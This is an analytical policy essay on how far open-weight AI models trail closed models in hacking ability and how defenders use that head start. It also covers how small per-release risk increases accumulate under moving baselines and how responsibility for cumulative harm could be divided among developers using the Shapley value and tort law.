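A model whose skill equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On CAISI's charts, a model rated 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving the same task, or about a 91% chance. This formula puts models on a common scale even if they haven't all taken the same tests. Its weakness is that it treats hacking as one skill. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, 57% to 41%, but GPT-5.5 was ahead on a set of hacking puzzles, 71% to 66%. An open-weight model can therefore be four months behind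 on one kind of hacking task and much further behind on another.

In October, Epoch AI estimated a longer gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, use an index that combines several hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

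The shortest recent estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models is for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days an open-weight model is behind the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

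### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the date on which researchers measure the gap. AISI measures it on the day an open-weight model comes out, while Epoch AI gets six to seven months by counting back from October, several weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. On its release date, GLM-5.3 was roughly four to six months behind, much closer to AISI's figure. Raschka reports that K3.1 Pro's gap was 64 days when the weights came out and grew to 93 days over the next month, because no open-weight model had overtaken it.

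The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. Estimates for GLM-5.2 alone range from 3.4 to almost seven months. The lowest comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on another Artificial Analysis index.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's single-skill hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
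| CAISI's hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

A model's general ability can be a poor guide to its hacking ability. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out. But it scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

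Public tests may also make open-weight models look more capable than they are, since developers can train on similar questions. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Many attackers also can't run the largest models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Someone with only a gaming computer may therefore wait longer than any of these estimates suggest.

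Open-weight models can stay the same number of months behind closed models while the gap in ability grows. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of hacking tasks AI could complete by how long the tasks take people. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models were also about 5.7 months behind closed ones. The best closed models could therefore handle tasks about twice as long as the best open-weight models.

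Forecasts of the gap have been inaccurate, some too low and others too high. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a trend line and projected that the gap in general ability would reach zero around December 3, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, overestimated the gap. In May he put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), but K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, which it matched in AISI's tests.

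### Which gap belongs in the formula

The time gap between closed and open-weight models shows how much sooner a leak would make a capability available. If someone had stolen and published Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, attackers would have had it nearly five months before they had GLM-5.3. For an ordinary open-weight release, the relevant figure is the time until another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which is usually shorter than the gap between closed and open-weight models.

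Recent releases give rough upper limits on how much sooner an open-weight model makes a capability available. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, and Moonshot planned to publish the more capable Kimi K3 by July 27. If Moonshot would have done so even without GLM-5.2's release, GLM-5.2 made its level of hacking skill available about six weeks sooner. GLM-5.3's weights came out 68 days before those of K3.1 Pro. If K3.1 Pro is at least as good at hacking, GLM-5.3 made that capability available at most 68 days sooner. At the invented case's rate of six extra incidents a month, 68 days would mean about 13 extra incidents.

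An assessor who used AISI's four to seven months instead would overstate the effect of these releases, because that figure measures how long defenders have to prepare for a capability after it first appears in a closed model.

### What defenders gain from waiting

Anthropic tried to make use of this period by giving trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, launched on April 7, 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). In its announcement, which Lambert quotes, Anthropic warned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days later.

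Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 flaws, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the fix reaches them. Suppose defenders get a model five months before attackers do and find flaws at a steady rate. If each flaw takes three months to fix and distribute, only those found in the first two months, or 40%, will be closed when attackers get the model. Cutting the repair time to one month would raise that share to 80%, doubling the benefit of the same head start.

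Repairs can even help attackers for a while. When programmers fix an open-source program, the change often appears in the public code before users receive the update, and anyone can study it to find the flaw. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to do this with Firefox, producing working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. If a victim visited a web page, the attacker could take files from their computer. Attackers still have to lure people to the page, as Lambert points out, but any Glasswing discovery that developers were still repairing in late August may have become easier to exploit once GLM-5.3 was public.

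Events so far don't make clear how much Glasswing's head start helped. A little over a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. "Black October" followed, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that included some in the software platform GitLab. More disclosures could mean that defenders are finding flaws faster, that attackers have more to work with, or both. Lambert largely stands by the acceleration argument but is nervous about it, and now doubts that "fine" was the right word for a world with an open-weight Mythos.

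The two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights that Z.ai announced on August 14 gave defenders much less time. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Axios reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during the delay. Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

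In the hypothetical case, a two-week delay would prevent about three incidents. Many repairs take longer than that to write, test and install. Z.ai's ledger suggests that the search for flaws began before the announcement, making the real head start somewhat longer than two weeks. But a count of flaws found doesn't show how many were fixed by August 28.

Moonshot AI left a similar interval but did not present it as a safety measure. It launched K3.1 Pro on its own service in late October and promised the weights by November 4. Anyone could sign up in the meantime, and the model refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so the interval gave defenders no special advantage. Z.ai's two weeks were more useful because only its partners had the model.

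### Would the capability have come anyway?

The whole argument depends on the date when somebody else would have published the capability. That date can be wrong for several reasons.

Other developers may leave the dangerous capability out of their models. Maier describes how Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's skill at writing exploits before publishing the weights. A prediction of the released model's hacking skill based on its general ability would have been too high.

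The release may also speed up later models, because other developers can copy its design or train it further instead of starting from scratch. Suppose, in the invented case, that without the release an even more capable model would come out after 12 months and raise the rate from ten incidents a month to 16. If the release helps another company finish that model three months sooner, it causes 18 more incidents, bringing the total from 30 to 48. The timing formula leaves out these 18 incidents because it is based on the assumption that the release changes nothing after the first five months.

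The size of this effect is uncertain. Good evidence of it would be a strong model that one company built on another's release and could not have built as quickly without it. GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro aren't evidence of the effect, because each developer built on its own model.

The hardest problem is that developers' predictions depend on one another. Suppose five developers have equally capable models ready, and each has a 20% chance of publishing in any month. The chance that at least one publishes that month is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, so the first release comes after about 1.5 months on average. If one developer decides never to publish, the monthly chance falls only to 59% and the average wait rises to 1.7 months. That decision delays the capability by about six days and prevents roughly one incident.

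If all five developers waited three months before publishing anything, they would delay the first release by three months and prevent 18 incidents. Each developer is right that it can achieve almost nothing by waiting alone. But the 20% may depend on each developer expecting the others to publish, which would make the prediction partly self-fulfilling.

Defenders of open release can answer that such restraint is unrealistic because a single developer can break it. Lawfare's commentary on the "unwinnable battle" makes a similar prediction. They may well be right when developers are in rival countries and no rule binds them all. But the claim then depends on evidence about those particular rivals, so a developer that makes it should say which of them would publish, when, and whether its own decision would affect theirs.

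If attackers can't already download a comparable model, the strongest evidence of when they could is a competitor's promise to publish weights by a certain date. An assessor can count the days until then and allow for a delay. A trend line supports only a wide range of dates, as Doubleword's forecast showed. If the case for a release depends on such a forecast, the assessor should also estimate the harm the release would cause if the other developers waited too. A government that can ask all the developers to wait needs that larger estimate.

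## How can releases that each add little add up to a large risk?

Publishing a model's weights raises the baseline for later releases. If each new model passes its assessment because it adds only a little to what attackers can already do, the total risk can keep rising without assessors finding a large increase from any single release.

### How the total rises

In the earlier invented example, attackers succeed in 20% of attempts with the best existing open-weight model and 24% with the new release. Suppose the 20% model was the fourth in a series that began when attackers had only web search and succeeded 4% of the time. All five developers follow the same rule: they may publish a model if it adds no more than five percentage points to the current baseline. Each release goes through the same steps:

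1. The developer compares its model with the best one that attackers can already download.
2. The model adds four points, so it passes.
3. The developer publishes the weights, which nobody can recall.
4. The model becomes the baseline for the next developer.

| Release | Success before | Success after | Added to the moving baseline | Added to web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 8% | 4 points | 4 points |
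| Second | 8% | 12% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 12% | 16% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth | 16% | 20% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Fifth | 20% | 24% | 4 points | 20 points |

No developer broke the rule or made a mistake, but attackers' success rate rose by 20 points. At 50 attempts a year, successful attacks would rise from two to 12. If the rule had used web search as a fixed baseline, only the first release would have passed.

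The rule limits the size of each step but not the number of steps. A single model that took attackers straight from 4% to 24% would have failed, while 20 releases that added one point each would have passed even more easily than the five did. In general:

> largest rise allowed in a year = limit per release × number of releases that year

A limit of five points per release allows a rise of five points a year if models are released annually, and 60 if they are released monthly. A developer could deliberately exploit this. If its new model reached 28%, eight points above the best existing one, it could publish a weakened version at 24% and the full version a few weeks later. The total can also rise without deliberate exploitation, because developers have commercial reasons to release models often.

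A limit that allows a percentage increase over the baseline looks stricter at first but becomes looser over time. Suppose each release may raise attackers' current success rate by a quarter. The first release would add only one point to the original 4%, but the eighth would add almost five and bring the rate to about 24%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in the overall risk from AI. It says that making open-weight releases depend on how much each adds to the last would be "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". It accepts that comparing a new model with others can be useful, but says this should not be the only comparison.

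Small steps are also hard to detect. Wallace and colleagues note that the margins of error on some of their gpt-oss tests were several percentage points wide. Suppose assessors in the example give every model 200 attempts. None of the five increases would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, so all five developers could truthfully report no significant difference from existing models. The 20-point difference between web search and the fifth release would be easy to detect, but an assessor who compares each new model only with the most recent existing one would never measure it.

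Real open-weight models have not improved in such even steps. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored about eight points above GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 then scored 22 points above Kimi K3. Under a limit of ten points over the best open-weight model, Kimi K3 would have passed and GLM-5.3 would have failed. But if the baseline had included the leading closed models without their safeguards, both releases would have passed because neither added anything to that baseline, despite a total rise of about 30 points. A per-release limit can therefore catch a sudden jump, but only if the baseline leaves out capabilities that attackers cannot use.

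### Gradual creep and a race to the bottom

Organisations that use moving baselines know about this problem. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning about successive open-weight releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen) links the danger to a shift towards baselines that include existing AI.

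Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning in their gpt-oss study and added that even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued at a similar pace. Because a developer can do little after publishing weights, they gave more weight to the comparison with existing technology than OpenAI had in earlier releases. But because published weights can't be recalled, every increase in risk is also permanent, which is an equally good reason to give more weight to the total risk.

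These warnings rest mainly on reasoning like the arithmetic above, not on data showing that harm has accumulated. The reasoning is sound, but we can't use it to estimate how fast the total risk is rising or how close it is to an unacceptable level.

Williams and colleagues at GovAI describe a slow and a fast version of this problem, in which companies weaken their safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. In the slow version, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic, many companies make small reductions and nobody notices the combined effect. Gradual change is also less likely to provoke a quick public backlash. In the fast version, a "race to the bottom", one company abandons a safety norm and the others soon follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the standard for all.

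How much harm the followers add depends on whether attackers would have switched models anyway. Suppose attackers send 100 harmful requests a year to each of five closed models, and each company blocks 95, so 25 get through in total. One company then weakens its safeguards and blocks only 50.

| | Requests that get through before the others follow | After all five have weakened their safeguards | Added by the four followers |
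|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker switches | 70 | 250 | 180 |
| Every attacker switches to the weakest model | 250 | 250 | 0 |

A company that lowers its safety standards to match a competitor's is assuming something close to the second row. Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers are so well informed about models or switch between them so readily, so the truth is probably somewhere in between.

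Weaker safeguards and open-weight releases can also reinforce each other. A company with a competitor clause could cite a published open-weight model to justify weakening the safeguards on its closed model. Attackers would then get the closed model's full help more often, so the next open-weight release would add less to what they can already do. Each developer could cite the other's decision to argue that its own adds little risk.

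OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's "to avoid a race to the bottom". This stops OpenAI from becoming the least protective developer, but the minimum it must meet still falls if the other developer's safeguards get weaker.

### Is "everyone else is doing it" ever a good excuse?

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong rejects using marginal risk to justify dangerous work and calls the practice "reasonableness-washing". Its author imagines a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses with poor security and has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The staff's conduct would still be unacceptable if another laboratory were just as careless. The author grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but not for putting everybody's life at risk. The author thinks developers should coordinate so that nobody builds systems with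 unacceptable risks.

The post also points out that a developer can reduce the marginal risk of each release by moving at the same pace in smaller increments. A cap on how fast any one developer may add risk would prevent this, but the author had not seen anyone propose one. Even with such a cap, total risk could still rise faster as more companies joined. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, together they add 10%.

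One commenter objected that nobody makes the argument the post attacks. The commenter wrote that people who build advanced AI justify it by claiming to improve the odds of a good future, not by claiming to add little risk. The author replied that the post was aimed at the adoption of marginal risk as an official concept, whatever individuals believe. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written versions of the argument into their safety frameworks, which supports the author's reply.

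In response to the earlier counterexample of three 80% risks, the author conceded that the estimate of each developer's share was naive, but correctly said that it works better when the risks are smaller. If each of three developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 2.97%. Without one of them it is 1.99%, so each adds almost exactly a third of the total.

The author also acknowledged that the risks may not be independent. If all three developers use the same technology and it has a fatal flaw, one more developer adds little risk, because the others would cause the disaster anyway. But an extra developer may also make the competition fiercer and push everyone to take more risks.

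The comparison with laboratories only partly fits open-weight releases. Each additional careless laboratory adds a new chance of an accident, but a second open-weight model with the same abilities mostly gives attackers something they already have. The virus example is therefore a weak argument against publishing an equivalent model. The argument about small steps applies in full, because it concerns a series of models, each slightly better than the last.

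### What defenders of marginal assessment get right

According to the first *International AI Safety Report*, there was a high-level consensus by January 2025 that assessors should judge the risks of openness by how much a release would "increase or decrease" a given risk. Supporters of this approach can accept that small increases add up and still think a single developer should decide whether to release a model based on how much that release would change the risk.

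They argue first that one developer's restraint may not lower the total. Suppose the third developer in the series withholds its 16% model. If the fourth and fifth publish anyway, attackers still reach 24%.

But this argument assumes that later developers ignore the five-point limit. If they follow it and the third model is withheld, the fourth developer's 20% model adds eight points to a 12% baseline and fails, at least until someone publishes a model in between. The third release would have added more than its own four points, because it would have allowed the fourth to pass. A developer that says restraint is pointless is therefore assuming that others will break the rule it uses to justify its own release. That may be realistic when some rivals are careless or in countries with different rules, but the developer should state the assumption openly.

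The second argument is that a static standard might burden only careful developers. If one developer stops at 12% while its rivals continue to 24%, it loses users to them and attackers are no worse off. Williams and colleagues consider it reasonable for a company to ask why it should spend time and money on precautions that don't make the world appreciably safer. They add that higher standards can also benefit a company, because a good safety record may help it attract customers and staff, give it more influence over future regulation and reduce the damage to its reputation after an incident.

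Higher test scores for attackers may not lead to more harm, because defenders can use the same models. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models help defenders build local protections and respond faster, and that the net effect depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers' capabilities. Suppose each release in the series adds four percentage points to attackers' success rate, but defenders use the same model to take away three. After five releases, the rate would have risen from 4% to 9% instead of 24%. Adding up the increases reported at release would greatly overstate the total. Assessors can avoid this error by measuring the total again against current defences, which could show either that the risk is under control or that defenders are falling behind.

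Some arguments for using marginal risk do not support a moving baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that when a risk existed before AI, as cyberattacks did, thresholds should usually refer to the increase caused by AI. Otherwise, AI developers would be held responsible for crime that would happen without AI. In the example, this is a good reason to subtract the 4% that attackers achieve with web search, but not the 16 points that earlier AI models added. The paper leaves open whether the baseline should include current AI systems.

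### Four ways to limit the total

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists the accumulation of risk across many developers as an open problem. It assigns the work to developers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations, and classes the problem as a shortcoming in implementation, not a lack of scientific consensus. At least four remedies are possible:

| Remedy | Effect on the five releases | Main cost | Who could operate it |
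|---|---|---|---|
| Report a fixed baseline beside the moving one | All five pass, but the fifth report shows a 20-point rise | Extra testing, with no power to stop a release | Each developer, with outside evaluators checking |
| Ceiling on absolute risk, set here at 15% success | The first two pass and the other three fail | Can block models that add nothing | A regulator, or a developer for its own models |
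| Shared budget of 12 points over two years | The first three pass and use it up | Developers may rush to publish | A regulator, or an industry body if members agree |
| Public body that tracks the total | All five pass unless the body can act on its findings | Public money, and access to models and incident data | A government institute or an international body |

Developers could immediately start reporting risk against a fixed baseline as well as the moving one, and open weights make this easier. A model published in 2023 is still available, so an assessor can run it through a new test without recruiting people to work without modern tools. The assessor should give the old and new models the same scaffold and the same amount of elicitation, so that the comparison reflects the models and not better software around them. An old model is an imperfect reference because the baseline then already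 includes some AI, and the model may score zero on every difficult task. For a baseline without AI, analysts can use the procedure from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, though it applies less directly to loss-of-control scenarios, which have no such baseline. Publishing the fixed-baseline figure stops nothing by itself, but it prevents a developer from presenting four points as the full increase in risk.

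Other dangerous industries already have absolute limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the US aviation limit mentioned earlier.

The nuclear limit applies to each plant and the aviation limit to each flight-hour, so the expected number of accidents can still rise as either industry grows. An AI regulator that copied these limits would limit the risk from each model but not necessarily the combined risk from all of them. To keep small increases from adding up to a large risk, the ceiling has to apply to the combined risk from everything attackers can use once the new model is out.

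Such a ceiling treats developers unequally. In the example, the first two developers take attackers close to the limit and the third has to stop, even though its model would add no more than each of theirs did. If a careless company then published a 24% model, the ceiling would still block the third developer's 16% model, even though that model would no longer help attackers. A regulator could allow an exception for models that add nothing to what attackers can already do. But each careless release would then allow everyone else to release models up to the new level, so the exception should require proof that attackers can already use something equally good.

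A ceiling also needs a safety margin. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should allow for later improvements in a model, tests that underestimate the model, and safeguards that fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies often leave out such margins. For an open-weight model the margin should be large, because later fine-tuning can add capability and the developer cannot correct a mistake.

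Combining different harms under one ceiling would be harder still. Companies mostly assess each risk separately in their existing frameworks, and nobody has settled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Separate ceilings for areas such as hacking and biological weapons would remove the need to weigh stolen money against deaths.

One remedy is a shared budget, which limits how much risk all developers together may add over a given period. A budget of 12 points allows three releases of four points or 12 releases of one, so a developer gains nothing by splitting a large step into small ones. This also addresses the LessWrong author's concern about ten companies each adding a little, because all ten draw on the same budget.

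If releases count against the budget in the order they arrive, each developer has a reason to publish quickly, perhaps before it has finished testing. The budget may also be used up before a developer can release a model that would be especially useful to doctors or defenders. Every developer has to accept the same test, since a company could otherwise choose one on which its model appears to add little risk. A developer outside the scheme could use up the whole budget with a single release. A voluntary industry agreement would be quicker to set up than a law, but it would bind only those who joined.

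Williams and colleagues think that both gradual and sudden erosion of standards are more plausible when no regulator or other body monitors the overall level of risk. UK AISI and CAISI already test leading open-weight models one at a time. They could also publish, every few months, how well attackers do with the best available combination of tools, repeating some tasks each time so that readers can see the trend.

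Capability tests would not be enough, because the total that matters is the harm done. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes three kinds of post-deployment evidence: where organisations use models, how people use the applications built on them, and what incidents follow. Developers disclose little about the first two, and voluntary incident databases are hard to combine. These problems are worse for open-weight models, because their developers cannot see what happens to downloaded copies. A body tracking the harm would need reports from hosting companies, police, insurers and victims of attacks.

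The remedies would work best if governments introduced them in stages. Developers can report both baselines now. A public body should then measure the total, since a government cannot sensibly set a ceiling without knowing how close attackers already are to it. A shared budget requires the most agreement between companies and countries, so it is the least likely to come soon. Until then, developers can follow Tse and colleagues' recommendation to review periodically whether cumulative trends have changed the level at which they should stop publishing.

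The total would not fall after reaching the ceiling, because the earlier models would remain available. Tse and colleagues say that if a developer reclassifies a published model as unacceptable, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. That means defences such as faster software repairs and screening of synthetic DNA orders, which can take years to build. A government with a 15% ceiling should therefore set a warning level well below it, perhaps at 10%, and start paying for those defences when attackers reach the warning level.

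## How can the total risk be divided among the releases?

The five releases in the series raised attackers' success rate from 4% to 24%, but it is less clear how many of those 20 percentage points each developer should be held responsible for. A court dividing compensation among several developers would have to decide this, as would a government that wanted them to share the cost of better defences.

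### Three ways to divide 20 points

The simplest rule assigns each model the risk it added beyond that of the models already available when it was released. The removal rule assigns each model the amount by which attackers' success would fall if that model disappeared today and the other four remained. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages what a model adds over every order in which the five could have been released.

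| Release | Success rate | Order of release | Removal today | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 4 points | 0 points | 0.8 points |
| Second | 12% | 4 points | 0 points | 1.8 points |
| Third | 16% | 4 points | 0 points | 3.1 points |
| Fourth | 20% | 4 points | 0 points | 5.1 points |
| Fifth | 24% | 4 points | 4 points | 9.1 points |
| Total | | 20 points | 4 points | 20 points |

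If the fifth model had not been released, attackers would use the fourth and succeed 20% of the time, so the removal rule assigns the fifth model four percentage points. It assigns nothing to the other four, because attackers would still have the fifth if any one of them were missing. The remaining 16 points are not assigned to any model, although attackers would not have gained them if none of the five had been released.

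Dividing the risk by order of release accounts for all 20 points, but each model's share depends on when it came out. If the 24% model had come out first, it would have added 20 points and the other four models nothing, even though attackers would have ended up with the same five models. The Shapley values would be the same in either order.

### How the Shapley value works

To illustrate the averaging, suppose only the 8% and 12% models exist. If the weaker one is released first, each adds four percentage points. If the stronger one is released first, it adds eight and the weaker one adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the weaker model adds two points and the stronger one adds six.

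Five models can be released in 120 different orders, but a shortcut from airport economics avoids the need to list them. *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2014) describes airlines that share the cost of a runway. Larger planes need a longer runway, and one long enough for the largest plane serves all the smaller ones at no extra cost. A natural solution is to divide the runway into segments and split the cost of each segment equally among the planes that need it. *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) shows that landing charges set this way equal the Shapley value.

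The same shortcut works for the five models if attackers always use the best one available, and if it succeeds wherever a weaker one would have. In every 100 attempts, attackers then have 20 extra successes, which fall into five groups:

| Extra successes | Models that could have enabled them | Charge to each of those models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All five | 0.8 points |
| 4 | Second to fifth | 1 point |
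| 4 | Third to fifth | 1.33 points |
| 4 | Fourth and fifth | 2 points |
| 4 | Fifth only | 4 points |

The third model could have enabled the first three groups, so its charge is 0.8 + 1 + 1.33, or about 3.1 points. The fifth could have enabled all of them, and its charge is about 9.1. In general, with *n* models ranked from weakest to strongest:

> charge to model *k* = the sum, for *j* from 1 to *k*, of (*sⱼ* − *sⱼ₋₁*) / (*n* − *j* + 1)

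Here *sⱼ* is attackers' success rate with model *j*, and *s₀* is their rate with only web search.

The shortcut fails if attackers gain from combining models, but the averaging still works. In the earlier example, a 20% model and a 24% model reached 30% when merged. If those are the only two models, the Shapley value assigns 11 points to the older one and 15 to the newer one, for a total of 26 points above web search. However, an assessor would need a success rate for every possible combination of models. Five models have 31 combinations, and 20 models have more than a million.

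Two mathematical results favor the Shapley value. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees* (Dubey, 1982) lists properties that a fair division of runway costs should have and proves that only the Shapley value has them all. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) explains a similar result for harms in general, using four properties. The charges must add up to the total, a participant that never adds to the harm must pay nothing, equal participants must pay equal amounts, and dividing two separate harms one at a time must give the same result as dividing them together.

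Someone who doesn't insist on the last property can defend other divisions. Thomson's survey includes a rule that charges participants in proportion to what each would have cost alone. In the example, this rule would assign the five models 1.3, 2.7, 4, 5.3 and 6.7 points. The fifth developer could reasonably call that division fair too.

### When each rule is useful

Dividing the risk by order of release amounts to using a moving baseline, so it suits a developer deciding whether to publish. The Shapley value would mislead that developer. Suppose a sixth developer has a model that also reaches 24% and has the same strengths as the fifth. Publishing it would give attackers nothing new, but its Shapley value would be 5.8 points. The fifth model's share would fall from 9.1 to 5.8 points, although that model would be no less dangerous. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the philosopher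 Derek Parfit (1984) rejects this "share-of-the-total" view, which gives each participant a fraction of the combined result, and looks instead at the difference each person's choice makes.

The removal rule suits a decision to withdraw a closed model, but it has little practical use once weights are public. It also gives an odd result once the sixth model is out. Removing any one of the six would then change nothing, so the rule would attribute none of the 20 points to any model.

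The Shapley value is most useful for dividing liability after harm has occurred. If the extra attacks cost victims $10 million, the first developer would pay $400,000 and the fifth about $4.6 million. The developers' payments cover the full amount, and none of them saves money by publishing a day later than a rival. A developer also never pays for capability that its own model lacked, so the first developer's charge cannot exceed four points, however dangerous the later models are.

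### Harms with more causes than they needed

The 16 points that the removal rule leaves over are an example of overdetermination, which means that more causes were present than were needed to produce the outcome. Courts have trouble with such cases because they usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. In a standard example that Ferey and Dehez discuss, two campers carelessly leave their fires burning, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so each camper can truthfully say that the lodge would have burned down anyway. Ferey and Dehez point out that the but-for test covers only what happens when one party is missing from the full group, and the removal rule has the same limit.

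Williams and colleagues at GovAI apply the problem to marginal risk with an example about asbestos. A worker has jobs at five mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's company can argue that its failure to protect the worker added no marginal risk, because the other four also failed. The removal rule would likewise assign no risk to any of the five mines. The order rule would assign all the risk to the second mine, where the exposure became sufficient. The Shapley value would assign a fifth to each mine.

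In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all the companies liable. Williams and colleagues think AI developers could face similar claims if several models contributed to one person's injury, for instance through intimate images made without consent.

Courts and legal scholars have developed several alternatives to the but-for test:

- **Sufficient causes.** The *Principles of European Tort Law* treat each activity as a cause if it would have done the damage alone at the same time. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law that many courts follow, takes a similar approach.
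- **Necessary parts of a sufficient set.** The legal scholar Richard Wright's "NESS" test counts an act as a cause if it belongs to some group of acts that was enough to do the harm, and the group would not have been enough without it. Every mine passes this test, because it can be paired with any other.
- **A shifted burden of proof.** Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, describes a 1948 California case in which two hunters fired at a quail and hit a third hunter. The court held both liable for the whole injury, though perhaps only one had hit him, because neither could prove that he had not.

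These tests identify the causes but don't measure how much each contributed. Ferey and Dehez use the Shapley value for that. In one of their examples, 75 units of a chemical are enough to kill the fish in a pond. One firm pours in 50 units and two others pour in 30 each. Under the but-for test, only the largest polluter is a cause, because the other two together would not have reached 75 units. The Shapley value assigns two-thirds of the damage to the largest polluter and a sixth to each of the others.

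A single AI-assisted attack may have a simpler cause than the asbestos case, because attackers often use one model while the others are only available. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, discusses a comparable case in which one person does something that will kill a victim, but a second person shoots the victim first. The second person caused the death, even though the victim would have died minutes later. By the same reasoning, if investigators know that an attacker used the fifth model, its developer is not excused just because the fourth would have worked too.

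Investigators often won't know which open-weight model was used in an attack, and a developer might be unable to prove that its model wasn't used. If a court shifted the burden of proof as in the quail case, several developers could be liable for an attack that involved only one of their models.

### Parfit on harm that people do together

The law can hold people liable for practical reasons, such as making sure victims are compensated. In a 1984 chapter, Parfit asked whether each person has also acted wrongly. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither made the outcome worse, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The set is the smallest group of acts without which the person would have escaped the harm.

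This definition can leave out some releases. Suppose the harm is that attackers now succeed more than 15% of the time. The smallest set of releases that developers could have withheld to prevent it is the third, fourth and fifth. The first two are left out because the success rate would have stayed at 12% with those models alone.

Parfit later withdrew part of the argument, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that "the mistake was mine". He still held that the two shooters together acted wrongly, but now thought that neither acted wrongly individually if we judge only by what actually happened. Whether each deserves blame depends on what they intended and had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both are guilty of attempted murder.

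When the revised view is applied to AI, a developer's expectations matter. A developer that publishes a dangerous model without checking whether attackers already have an equal one can't defend itself by finding out later that they did. A developer that is sure others will publish has a better excuse. But Parfit adds that if people lose nothing by holding back, and there is any chance that enough others will hold back too, they ought to do so. Companies usually do lose something by holding back, and then they face a coordination problem. Parfit also says that shooters who agreed on the plan beforehand both acted wrongly, since each made it more likely that the other would fire. Likewise, a developer whose plans encourage rivals to publish has played a part in their releases.

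Other philosophers object to the original argument. Eggleston finds it inconsistent to say that taking part in a harmful group matters while rejecting shares of the total. Petersson replies that an act can be wrong because of its own causal connection to the harm, even if the harm would have occurred without it. On this view, a translation model released in the same week as the fifth release would share none of the blame, because it could not have helped with the attacks. In *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) makes the more practical objection that Parfit assumes there is an easy way to work out the responsibility for each act from the total effect of many.

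### Objections to charging one developer for what others did

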